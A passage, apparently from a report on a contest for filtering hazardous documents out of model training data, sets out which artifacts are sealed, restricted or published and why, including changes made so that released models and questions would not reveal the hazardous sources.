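| Forget corpus | Restricted to programs and vetted people in a secure workspace | It would help someone retrain any filtered model. |
| Baseline hazard classifier | Restricted to the same workspace | An outside engineer could not build one nearly as good from public materials. |
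| Hazardous test questions | Sealed | They are too sensitive to publish, and secrecy prevents contamination. |
| Removal lists and filtered datasets | Sealed, with overlap percentages published | Several lists together would single out the hazardous documents. |
| Results | Total scores published to the nearest 2 points, per-question results sealed | Detailed results would show which documents the sealed test depends on. |
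| Trained models | Unfiltered model and finalists' models published after the contest | They allow others to study filtering, and similar models are already public. |
| Record linking each question to its paper | Never collected | It would be a reading list, and writers need only note which group of papers they used. |
| Experts' ranking of documents by danger | Never collected | A yes-or-no label is enough to train a filter, and a leaked ranking would be worse than a leaked corpus. |

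In its first draft, the group planned to publish proxy questions drawn from the forget corpus. Someone then noticed that vetted users could match the questions to their source papers, so the group drew them from a separate set of papers instead, which took some extra work.

Under the draft, the group would also have released all 60 small models trained during the contest. Comparing any one of them with the unfiltered model gives a noisy indication of what its filter removed, but averaging 60 comparisons would cancel much of the noise. The group therefore tested the unfiltered model and the five finalists' models together, found that they sorted documents little better than the public blocklist, and released only those six.

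The plan has drawbacks. Unvetted researchers can work only on winemaking and the proxy questions, and losing teams can't examine the documents that a better filter caught. If an outside engineer with newer tools later builds a classifier nearly as good as the group's own, the panel should check the baseline again with the six models and the blocklist that are already public, then reconsider whether to publish it.
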